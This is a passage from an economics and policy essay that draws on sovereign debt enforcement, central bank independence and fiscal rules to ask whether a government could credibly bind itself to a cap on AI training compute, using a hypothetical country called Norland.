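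Philip's case supports Eaton and Gersovitz in one respect, since he returned to his creditors because he needed credit. But it also fits Bulow and Rogoff's warning, because he had no large savings abroad and the Genoese could keep rival lenders away. His creditors renegotiated defaults in hard times and priced the risk in advance, rather than excluding him forever as the simple model assumes.

The political scientist Michael Tomz reached a similar view of reputation in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of bond markets. He argues that lenders learn how reliable a borrower is by watching how it behaves in hard times. New borrowers pay higher interest rates until they have built a record of repayment, a pattern that Cox uses to explain England's high rates in the 1690s. When most of Latin America defaulted in the 1930s, Argentina kept paying. Britain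 bought most of Argentina's beef and could have threatened that trade, but Argentina also paid American bondholders, whose government had far less trade to threaten. Fear of losing the British market therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

### Gunboats and customs houses

Powerful creditor countries sometimes collected debts by force. Britain and France took control of much of Egypt's revenue after its default in 1876, and Britain occupied the country six years later. In 1905 the United States took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses. It gave the Dominican government 45% of the customs revenue and kept most of the rest for the country's creditors.

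The economic historians Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier tested whether investors valued such threats. In 1904, President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States might intervene in Latin American countries that did not pay their debts. Using weekly bond prices, they found that the bonds of countries within American reach rose by an average of 74% after the United States announced the policy and showed that it would enforce it. In *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (2010), they studied defaulters around the world between 1870 and 1913. The extra interest a defaulter paid on its debt fell by roughly 8 percentage points after foreigners sent warships or took control of its finances.

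Some of that fall may be due to the debt reductions that often accompanied foreign control. Tomz also doubts that creditor governments often fought for bondholders. He finds that default did little to raise a country's risk of a military clash with them, and he attributes the European blockade of Venezuela in 1902 mainly to other claims, such as damage to foreigners' property in its civil wars. The bond prices show that investors thought force would work in the Caribbean. But they are weak evidence about binding a great power, because nobody was in a position to seize the customs houses of Britain or the United States.

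### The judge who could not command Argentina

Lawsuits have partly replaced warships as a way to make governments repay their debts. In *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein collected the cases creditors had brought against defaulting governments in American and British courts since the 1970s. They found that fewer than a tenth of defaults led to such suits in the 1980s, compared with about half in recent years. They also found that a suit makes it harder for a government to borrow abroad, because courts can intercept the money.

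Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of bonds in 2001, and by 2010 holders of about 93% of the bonds had exchanged them for new ones worth far less. Several investment funds, led by NML Capital, refused and sued for full payment in New York. They won, but Argentina ignored the judgments. In 2012 NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it.

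The funds had more success when they targeted the payment system. Judge Thomas Griesa barred Argentina from paying the holders of its new bonds unless it also paid the funds. Although he could not make Argentina's president obey, he could forbid the New York bank that passed on the payments from handling them. Argentina defaulted again in July 2014, this time on creditors it wanted to pay. A new president, Mauricio Macri, took office in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad again. In 2016 his government agreed to pay the four main funds about $4.65 billion and then sold $16.5 billion of new bonds.

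Argentina itself gave the court this power by issuing bonds under New York law to attract buyers. The funds still waited almost fifteen years, and it took a change of government to get them paid. Such an order works slowly, and only on a state that still wants something from places under the court's jurisdiction.

### Who has such a hold over a state with its own chips?

Governments repaid their debts when lenders could withhold something the state would need again, or when lenders held power within the state. Norland's army already owns 20,000 H100s, so it can train its forbidden model before a refusal to sell it more chips begins to hurt. Its stockpile plays the same role as the defaulter's foreign bank account in Bulow and Rogoff. Even without a stockpile, the army might find another seller. North and Weingast note that medieval kings who had usually honoured their debts tended to repudiate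 them once a second, richer source of money appeared. Edward I of England, for example, seized the wealth of the country's Jews after Italian merchants had begun to lend on a larger scale.

However, an army that wants to keep up must replace its chips as they age. Foreign suppliers could therefore gain leverage over Norland if they acted together, as the Genoese did, and if Norland could not make its own chips. Norland's parliament could also copy the limits that the English Parliament put on William III, by funding military data centres one year at a time and renewing the money only after inspecting how the army had used them. This would help only if a majority in parliament wanted the cap to hold.

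That majority is harder to find for a compute cap than for a debt. Bondholders lose money as soon as the government stops paying, and they know it. The people a cap protects are spread across the whole population, and few of them would notice a breach. Some companies would have a stronger interest in the cap, such as those specialising in small models, but others would want it removed. The example of the Whig financiers suggests that supporters of a cap need not be a majority themselves. They could join a party that wanted their votes on other issues, provided the party was disciplined enough to support the cap in return. They would have one advantage over lenders, since many voters already think AI is moving too fast.

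Two differences make the debt record look too encouraging. A missed payment is public at once, whereas a forbidden training run may stay hidden until the model is finished. Defaulting also never made a king powerful enough to stop depending on others. Charles II gained about a year's revenue by defaulting and had to ask Parliament for money again the following year, but a government that expected lasting dominance from its forbidden model would not expect to need anyone's help afterward.

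## Does central bank independence survive a government that wants to end it?

A government that owes money in its own currency can cheat its lenders without missing a payment by letting prices rise and repaying them in money that buys less. To reassure people that it won't, it can hand control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers cannot easily instruct or dismiss. Many countries have done this, at least on paper, and economists have studied the results more closely than those of any other kind of delegation.

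### Why governments inflate more than they promise

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), the economists Robert Barro and David Gordon reduced the time inconsistency of monetary policy to a short calculation. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheap for firms and they hire more people, which pleases the government. In a simplified version, the government tries to minimise this loss:

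(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures the harm inflation does, and b is what the government gains from each point of surprise. When the government acts, people have already formed their expectations. Another point of inflation adds aπ to the harm and b to the gain, so the government stops where the two are equal:

π = b/a

The public can do this calculation too, and expects b/a from the start. There is then no surprise and no extra hiring, but the inflation remains. With a = 1 and b = 4, the government's losses are:

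| Inflation the public expects | Loss if inflation is 0% | Loss if inflation is 4% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | −8 |
| 4% | 16 | 8 |

Whatever the public expects, the government does better with 4% inflation than with 0%, so nobody believes a promise of 0%. The country ends up with a loss of 8, when it would have lost nothing if the government could have made a credible promise and kept it.

### A banker who hates inflation

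In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If a is 4 instead of 1 for this "conservative" central banker, b/a falls from 4% to 1%.

The drawback appears when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by e if the bank kept inflation where people expected it. The bank can soften the blow by allowing some extra inflation. To include this, replace the simple gain from surprise with a wish to keep output close to a target, which lies k above its normal level. The same steps then give:

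average inflation = k/a

fall in output = e × a/(1 + a)

Average inflation falls as *a* rises, but output absorbs more of the shock. The table uses *k* = 4, shocks of 2 points, and *a* = 1 for the public.

| Banker's weight on inflation (a) | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4% | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Infinite | 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

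The public does best with a central banker who is stricter than the public itself, but not a fanatic. Norland would face the same choice of how strict an official to appoint if it had a commissioner decide on exemptions from its compute cap. A strict commissioner would refuse the companies that ministers wanted to favour, but might also refuse a hospital consortium with a good case, or a team that needed a large model to find flaws in the power grid's software before attackers did.

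Rogoff assumes that the government does not interfere with its central banker. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government tempted to inflate will also be tempted to overrule the banker. Whether independence works therefore depends on how hard the banker is to remove.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A central bank's legal independence is what the law grants it, while its actual independence is its freedom to set policy against the government's wishes. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1 on sixteen criteria, such as the governor's term, who can dismiss the governor, and who has final authority over policy. Limits on lending to the government made up half of the score.

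"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" (1992) uses the turnover of central bank governors to measure actual independence. If a country replaces its governor more than once every four or five years, the governor will probably not outlast the politicians. Argentina changed governors almost once a year between 1950 and 1989. Among rich countries, those with higher scores for legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score was almost useless for predicting inflation, but turnover predicted it well.

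The turnover of central bank governors can also be a misleading measure of independence. A governor may stay in office for decades by doing what the president asks, and high inflation can lead to a dismissal as well as result from one.

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, provides the best-known evidence for independence. It compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and between 7% and 9% in Spain, Italy and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly or have more unemployment.

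But evidence from sixteen countries cannot establish which way the causation runs. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on both low inflation and an independent bank. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that the financial industry loses from inflation and, where it is strong, lobbies for both. This objection fits what happened in 1997, when Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, wanted to revalue the central bank's gold to improve the budget figures. An ordinary act of parliament protected the bank, and the government had a parliamentary majority. The bank protested, the public took its side, and Waigel backed down.

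In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson studied where central bank independence makes a difference. They followed several dozen countries from the 1970s to the 2000s, compared inflation before and after each country strengthened its central bank law, and grouped the countries by how tightly other institutions constrained their politicians. Inflation fell most where those constraints were moderate. Reform changed little where the constraints were strong, because policy was already fairly good, or where they were weak, because rulers ignored the new law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more legal independence in the 1990s, but its government still printed money until prices were doubling within days.

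The reforms also had a side effect called the seesaw. In some countries, government spending rose after the central bank became independent, perhaps because politicians who could no longer use loose monetary policy to win support used spending instead. If Norland's ministers lost the power to grant exemptions, they might instead rewrite the rules for counting FLOP.

In *The Limits of Delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage looked at who could overrule the central bank, using data from 1975 to 1994. Independent banks did more to lower inflation in countries with several veto players (actors who can each block a change in policy), and governments there were less likely to replace the bank's governor after a change of power. Both effects were stronger when the veto players disagreed. A president who controls parliament can quickly change the law or replace the governor, but if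 two parties share power, one that is content with the bank can stop the other from doing either.

Politicians can also influence a bank without changing anyone's job. For *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. About two-fifths of the banks came under pressure at least once, nearly always to loosen policy, and legal independence gave them little protection.

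Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archives to count meetings and calls between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Most contacts are innocent, so to identify pressure in the data, Drechsel used Nixon's campaign to make the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, loosen policy before the 1972 election. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 8% without raising output. The estimate depends heavily on one president. Still, Nixon never had to dismiss Burns, so an index of central bank independence based on the law or on the turnover of central bank heads would have missed the episode.

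### Turkey's six governors

A 2001 law gave Turkey's central bank the freedom to set interest rates. When Turkey moved to a presidential system in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used a decree to take control of appointments to the bank. Erdoğan believes high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think.

In July 2019, with the main rate of Turkey's central bank at 24%, President Erdoğan dismissed the bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, and complained that he had not followed instructions to cut the rate. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut it to 8.25% within a year. The lira fell, and in November 2020 Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal, who raised the rate to 19% by 18 March 2021. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal two days later, on a Saturday. When markets opened on Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15%.

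The fourth governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, started cutting interest rates in September 2021. The lira lost more than 40% of its value that year, and official inflation reached 85% in October 2022. Erdoğan still won re-election in May 2023, then reversed the policy. He appointed a respected finance minister and a fifth governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised the rate from 8.5% to 45% before resigning in February 2024. Her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised it to 50%. By the end of 2025 inflation had fallen to about 31%.

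Each dismissal was public and drew a severe market reaction, yet Erdoğan kept to his low-rate policy for more than two years after sacking Ağbal. In the earlier formula, p was close to 1 and ℓ was large, but he either thought cheap credit was worth more or did not accept that his policy was to blame. In June 2024, Turkey's Constitutional Court struck down the decree's rules on appointing and dismissing governors because they belonged in an act of parliament. It gave the authorities a year to replace them, and Erdoğan's coalition had a majority in parliament. The bank's freedom since 2023 has therefore depended less on the law than on Erdoğan's willingness to tolerate high rates.

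### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The US president appoints the Federal Reserve's seven governors, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms. The governors vote on interest rates with five of the twelve regional bank presidents. The law allows the US president to remove a governor only "for cause". Dozens of other American agencies had similar protection until President Trump began dismissing their members in early 2025.

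President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court allowed him to keep her out of office while she challenged the dismissal, but it suggested that the Fed was a special case. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) quotes her view that the Fed's independence has "the same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of the other agencies.

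On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, at will. The ruling overturned a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court's reasoning probably extends to any commission that regulates private parties, judges cases against them or takes them to court.

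On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while the case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, after another official accused her of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies it. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that courts can review a president's reasons, that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

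Roberts's explanation is close to the economists'. He wrote that Congress created the country's first national bank during the Revolutionary War because it had printed so much money that it needed to "tie its own hands". Private shareholders chose most or all of the directors of the early banks, including 20 of the 25 at the Second Bank of the United States. But his history also includes a president who lawfully ended a central bank's independence. The Second Bank needed Congress to renew its charter, and in 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal. Voters then re-elected him. The country had no central bank for almost 80 years and went through repeated financial panics.

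The ruling in Cook's favour is narrow. The Court did not decide whether the accusation against her, if true, would be cause for dismissal. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, a commentary by political scientists, concludes that the Fed's protection in the courts "hangs by that tenuous thread". Trump immediately promised to try again. The White House has set up a three-member committee to hear the charges. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that all three members are Trump appointees or advisers, including the president's chief economic adviser. Cook's lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026), and officials have threatened to hold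 it without her.

Trump also pressed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, to lower interest rates. On 16 July 2025, after reports that he was about to fire Powell, the dollar and share prices fell and long-term borrowing costs rose. Within about an hour Trump called a dismissal highly unlikely. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department was criminally investigating his testimony to Congress about an office renovation. A federal judge blocked the department's subpoenas in March. According to the German broadcaster DW, the judge found "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and concluded that the department wanted to make Powell cut rates or resign. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was not seeking re-election, refused to support Trump's choice of successor, Kevin Warsh, until the department dropped the case. The committee that had to approve Warsh was so evenly divided that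 one senator could hold up the nomination. The department dropped the case in April, and the full Senate confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45 in May, according to ABC News' *Senate confirms Fed chair nominee Kevin Warsh, ending standoff over Powell probe* (2026).

Warsh then disappointed the president. On 16 September the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the Fed held rates at 3.75% to 4%. Two officials, including Cook, dissented because they wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

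So far, the Fed has kept its independence in practice. Trump had to get past a judge, a senator and five Supreme Court justices, whereas Erdoğan needed nobody's consent, as Keefer and Stasavage would expect. But one more vote for Trump on the Court, or a more obedient senator, could have changed the outcome. Outsiders also can't tell whether the threat of dismissal has influenced officials less stubborn than Cook. Roberts warned that a governor who could lose the job over any past misstep would think about that when deciding how to vote.

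### What would an independent compute authority lack?

Suppose Norland set up an independent compute authority modelled on a central bank. Five commissioners with long terms would decide on exemptions from the cap, inspect data centres and punish breaches. If they worried about dangerous models more than ministers did, they would resemble the conservative central bankers Rogoff proposed. The record of central banks gives several reasons to expect the authority to be weaker than a central bank.

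In the United States, the authority's legal protection would probably fail from the start. It would license and punish private companies, and the Supreme Court now regards that as work the president must control. The Court exempted the Fed largely because the national banks of 1791 and 1816 had also been independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases. Regulation of computing power has no precedent from that period.

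Congress could still make a compute authority harder to misuse. The briefing on *Slaughter* mentions rules that let an agency act only with a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. If the law banned training runs above the cap unless four of the five commissioners approved an exemption, and a president fired three of them, the commission could not grant one until the Senate confirmed replacements. But the two remaining commissioners could not punish violations either, so rules of this kind also make it easier for a president to stop enforcing the cap.

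Markets also help protect central bank independence. Traders responded to Ağbal's dismissal as soon as they could, and to the reports about Powell within minutes. They had money at stake and didn't need to investigate, because an interest rate works only if everyone knows it. A forbidden training run, by contrast, can stay secret. Even if a government openly exempted a company from compute restrictions, there is no obvious price that would fall, and the company's share price would probably rise.

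Norland could try selling bonds whose price would reflect how likely investors thought it was to breach the compute cap. In 2022 Chile sold $2 billion of bonds that pay up to a quarter of a percentage point more interest if the country misses its climate targets. Norland's bonds could pay more if independent inspectors reported a breach or lost access to a data centre, which would give investors a reason to watch. But Chile's penalty comes to at most $5 million a year, and a government that expected a breach to bring lasting dominance would ignore a penalty a thousand times as large.

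Nearly everyone who earns a wage or has savings notices inflation, and bankers and bondholders notice it first, which is why the German central bank had defenders in 1997. A breach of a compute cap would not show up in anyone's shopping bills. An exemption might give the cap's own supporters a better and cheaper assistant, and any harm might come years later, if at all. The authority would therefore have to win defenders by publishing each application for an exemption, along with the commissioners' votes and reasons, so that journalists and rival companies could tell when ministers had interfered. Publishing would help less in military cases, where the authority would need to keep some details secret.

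The last difference matters most for the promise to obey. A central bank operates its own policy instrument. When the Fed wants higher interest rates, it pays commercial banks more on the money they keep with it, and other rates follow. It needs no minister, court or police force to do this, and it funds itself. If the law forbids it to lend to the government, it can enforce the ban by refusing to transfer money to the finance ministry. This may be why Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti gave limits on lending so much weight.

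A central bank can refuse to lend to the government, but a compute authority with only inspectors and fines would have no such power over Norland's army. If the guards at a classified site turned its inspectors away, the commissioners could only appeal to the ministers who commanded the guards. The commissioners could refuse the army only if they controlled something it needed for training, such as the chips or the keys that keep them running. Ministers who wanted the forbidden model would then have to take control of the authority first. They could probably do it, but people would see them dismissing the commissioners, as in Turkey.

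## Do fiscal rules restrain the governments that write them?

A government that promises to keep its deficit below 3% of national income (GDP) is in much the same position as Norland's government with its compute cap. It chose the limit, produces the figures that show whether it has complied, and can usually change the law. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, counts 122 economies with a fiscal rule, meaning a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue.

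Between 2004 and 2024, these countries exceeded their deficit limits 47% of the time and their debt limits 44% of the time. Some of these overruns broke no rule, because some limits take effect only at a future date and governments may lawfully suspend others in an emergency.

### The parts of a fiscal rule

A fiscal rule starts with a ceiling, such as the EU's limit of 3% of GDP for deficits. A recession raises the deficit even if ministers do nothing, because people pay less tax and claim more benefits. Many countries therefore limit the "structural" deficit, which leaves out the effect of the business cycle. Suppose a country has a deficit of 3% of GDP while its economy is 2% below its normal size, and each missing point of output costs the budget half a point. The structural deficit is

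3 − (0.5 × 2) = 2% of GDP

But nobody can observe an economy's normal size. If officials decide that the economy is 4% below normal, the structural deficit falls to 1% without the government saving any money. Gordo argues in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* that the EU's reliance on such estimates made it easier for governments to justify missing their targets. A compute cap that adjusted for better algorithms would have the same weakness. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, and ministers who wanted a loose cap would choose the lowest one.

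More than two-thirds of fiscal rules now include an escape clause, which lets the government suspend the rule in a war, natural disaster or deep recession. About 50 countries used one or otherwise suspended their rules in 2020, when the pandemic began. Thirty-six clauses were still active in 2023 and ten in 2024. The West African Economic and Monetary Union suspended its members' common rules in April 2020 and has never formally reinstated them. When clauses set a time limit, the average is 1.7 years, but few clauses require the government to publish a plan for returning to the rule.

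An escape clause would be more dangerous in a compute cap than in a budget rule. If Norland suspended its cap for one year, its army could use its 20,000 H100s for a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the limit, and would still have the model after the cap was restored.

The same difference makes compute limits harder to back with correction mechanisms, which set out what a government must do after exceeding its limit. About 40% of countries with fiscal rules have one. A government that borrows too much this year can make up for it by borrowing less later. Norland could make its army switch off its chips for six months after a forbidden training run, but the army would still have the model. The army would also have to delete it, and outsiders could hardly confirm that no copy remained.

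Around the world, 54 independent fiscal councils check official forecasts and report publicly on whether governments are keeping to their rules. They cannot set taxes or spending, so their influence depends on whether others act on their reports. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from its council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors sold government bonds, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation within a month. Hungary's council criticised the budget of Viktor Orbán's new government in 2010, and parliament, which his party controlled, took away the council's funding within months.

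### Do countries with rules borrow less?

Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but that may be because thrifty countries are more likely to adopt rules, a problem economists call endogeneity. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, combined the results of 30 studies. Taken at face value, the studies showed that rules restrain borrowing. But those that ignored endogeneity tended to exaggerate the effect, and journals appeared to favor studies in which rules worked. The effect was no longer statistically significant after correcting for these biases.

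Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, tried to separate the effect of rules from the effect of thrift, using data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. In an ordinary comparison, countries with rules had budget balances 0.8% of GDP better than countries without. Caselli and Reynaud then relied only on variation linked to neighbours' rules, because a rule in a bordering country makes a government more likely to adopt one but should not otherwise affect its budget. The estimated effect was about as large but so imprecise that it might have been zero, which leaves open whether the average rule works.

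They found a clearer effect for well-designed rules. They scored each rule on features such as its legal basis, independent monitoring and correction mechanism. Moving from a rule near the bottom quarter of the scale to one near the top quarter improved the budget balance by 0.64% of GDP. But the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out European countries, and the scores measure how a rule is written, not how a government applies it.

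Other researchers disagree about how fiscal rules should be designed. López-Villavicencio (2024) finds that EU countries with a balanced-budget rule in their constitution did no better than countries that simply complied with the budget balance rule, and concludes that strong rules are not necessary for discipline. *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules*, a survey of recent research, concludes that rules in general reduce deficits and borrowing costs, but that more research is needed on whether governments respond with accounting tricks.

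The EU has unusually detailed records of compliance. The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* compares each member state's figures with four fiscal limits, without allowing for any legal excuses the EU may have accepted. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in slightly more than half of all cases. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal did so a third of the time or less.

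After 2011 the EU tolerated misses of up to 0.5% of GDP on two of its fiscal limits. The average miss among countries that broke those limits then settled at about 0.5% of GDP, as if governments were treating the tolerance as part of the limit. If Norland copied the European Commission's 30% margin of error for compute estimates, its army might plan every run for 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Countries that already had an independent fiscal watchdog before 2011 complied about 20 percentage points more often than those that set one up later. Larch, Jankovics and Busse found in *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* that, among the 22 countries that signed a treaty in 2012 to back the EU's limits with national law, those with better correction mechanisms also complied more. In both cases, governments that cared more about debt may also have built better institutions.

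### Rules with an enforcer outside the government

The best evidence that a fiscal rule can change behaviour comes from Italian towns, whose limits the national government imposed. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) uses a change in the law to study them. In 1999 Italy limited the growth of every municipality's deficit, and in 2001 it exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Towns that broke the rule could lose 5% of their annual transfers from the state and the right to hire staff.

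Grembi and colleagues measured how the gap between towns just above and just below 5,000 inhabitants changed after the 2001 exemption. This separated the effect of the exemption from that of mayors' pay, which was already higher above the line before 2001. They found that exempt towns ran deficits about €20 per inhabitant higher, or 2% of the budget. These towns also had lower tax rates, which makes it unlikely that the rule had only changed how towns presented their accounts. Deficits rose only where the mayor could stand for re-election.

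Many Italians had expected the rule to fail because the country had a poor reputation for enforcing its laws. It worked under a higher government that kept the accounts and controlled some of the money. The Italian state, which had no comparable authority above it, was among the worst at keeping to the EU's fiscal limits.

American states write their own balanced-budget rules. *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits* (Bohn and Inman, 1996) compared 47 states between 1970 and 1991. Some states only had to plan a balanced budget at the start of the year, while others had to end the year in balance. The end-of-year rules improved budgets if they were in the state's constitution and voters elected the supreme court. Planning rules had no significant effect, and neither did rules in ordinary law or rules enforced by politically appointed judges. States under the effective rules cut spending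 and saved the surplus for bad years, and Bohn and Inman found little sign that they had moved deficits into other accounts.

It is not clear that judges are the reason politicians comply. Kelemen and Teo (2014), in *U.S. politicians adhere to balanced budget rules*, point out that courts have almost never enforced such rules in 170 years. They think politicians obey because they fear the bond markets. The threat of court enforcement can restrain politicians even if courts rarely act, so the two findings are compatible, but states that elect their judges may also differ in other ways. If politicians comply because of the bond markets, the American rules are less encouraging for a compute cap, since no such investors would punish a government for breaking it.

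The lesson about when to check is easier to apply to compute restrictions. An inspector who only approves the army's plan for a training run is like a court that only reviews the budget forecast. The inspector also needs to measure afterward how much compute the army used.

### France and Germany in 2003

The EU's deficit limit had a weak point from the start, because the governments it restrained also decided whether to punish each other. Germany had insisted on the rules in the 1990s, when its finance minister, Waigel, was their leading advocate. By 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit, and the European Commission wanted to move them a step closer to fines. The member states' finance ministers had to decide. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November the ministers put both cases on hold.

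The EU's Court of Justice ruled the following year that the ministers had no power to suspend the procedure in the way they did. But the court could not force them to vote for penalties, and in 2005 the EU made the rules more flexible. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, then set the fines at zero. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked that year why it had given France more time, and he said it was "because it is France".

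Each minister could expect to need leniency one day, so each had a reason to grant it. Hurwicz's circle of guards fails in the same way when the guards share the treasure. If the states with the most chips judged each other's breaches of a compute cap, they might be lenient for the same reason. The EU has been stricter about misreporting than about deficits. In 2015 the ministers fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending.

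### Automatic cuts in Washington

The United States tried to take the decision to punish breaches of its fiscal rule away from politicians. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set deficit targets that fell to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, spending would be cut automatically, half from defence and half from other programmes. The Act's sponsors hoped that nobody would want such crude cuts, so Congress and the president would agree on better ones.

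The law gave the job of calculating the cuts to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this part because Congress could remove the Comptroller General and may not control an official who carries out the law. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget by two years.

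| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government missed every target, including the easier ones. The law tested only the forecast at the start of the year, so the government could avoid cuts by making optimistic assumptions, and nothing happened if the deficit turned out larger. By autumn 1990 the law would have required cuts of about a third in many programmes. Changing the law was easier than making such severe cuts, so Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced it with a different set of limits.

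### Meeting the target on paper

In 1989 Congress moved a military payday from the start of the 1990 fiscal year to the last days of the 1989 one. The troops received the same money, but the spending counted toward a year whose deficit test was already over. Economists call such tricks creative accounting. France used a larger one in 1997, when it needed a deficit of no more than 3% of GDP to join the euro. The state took over the pension obligations of the telephone company France Télécom in return for a single payment worth almost 0.5% of GDP. The payment reduced that year's deficit, but the state would have to pay the pensions later.

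Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti analysed this behaviour in *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (2004). A government that has to meet a limit can make real savings or use tricks, and it chooses the mixture that is least painful. In a simplified version, a government is over its limit by x. Let h measure how painful real savings are and v how difficult it is to get away with tricks, and suppose that both become harder the more the government relies on them. It then covers this much of the gap with tricks:

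x × h / (h + v)

If the gap is 6, h is 2 and v is 1, the government closes 4 of the gap with tricks and only 2 with savings. If better auditors raise v to 4, it closes 2 with tricks and 4 with savings. The fine for exceeding the limit is not in the formula, so increasing it does not change this split. A larger fine may persuade the government to close a gap it would otherwise have left open, but if v is 1, the government will still close two-thirds of that gap with tricks.

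Each of the common tricks has a counterpart for compute.

| In a budget | Under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| Moving a payment into a year that officials have already checked | Splitting one long training run into two that each stay below the cap |
| Leaving certain public bodies out of the deficit, as Costa Rica has done | Giving the run to a contractor or an ally that the cap does not cover |
| Counting a one-off payment but not the pensions promised in return | Counting a small model but not the large one from which developers distilled it |
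| Assuming fast economic growth | Approving a run on its planned compute and never checking the total |

A broad definition would prevent some of these tricks, for example by counting all the compute that went into a model, whoever supplied it. But every new definition gives officials something else to interpret, and only people with access to the data centre could check most of the figures.

### Why the Swiss rule has lasted

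Switzerland adopted its "debt brake" by referendum in December 2001, with 85% of voters in favour. The limit on federal spending is

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend GDP / actual GDP)

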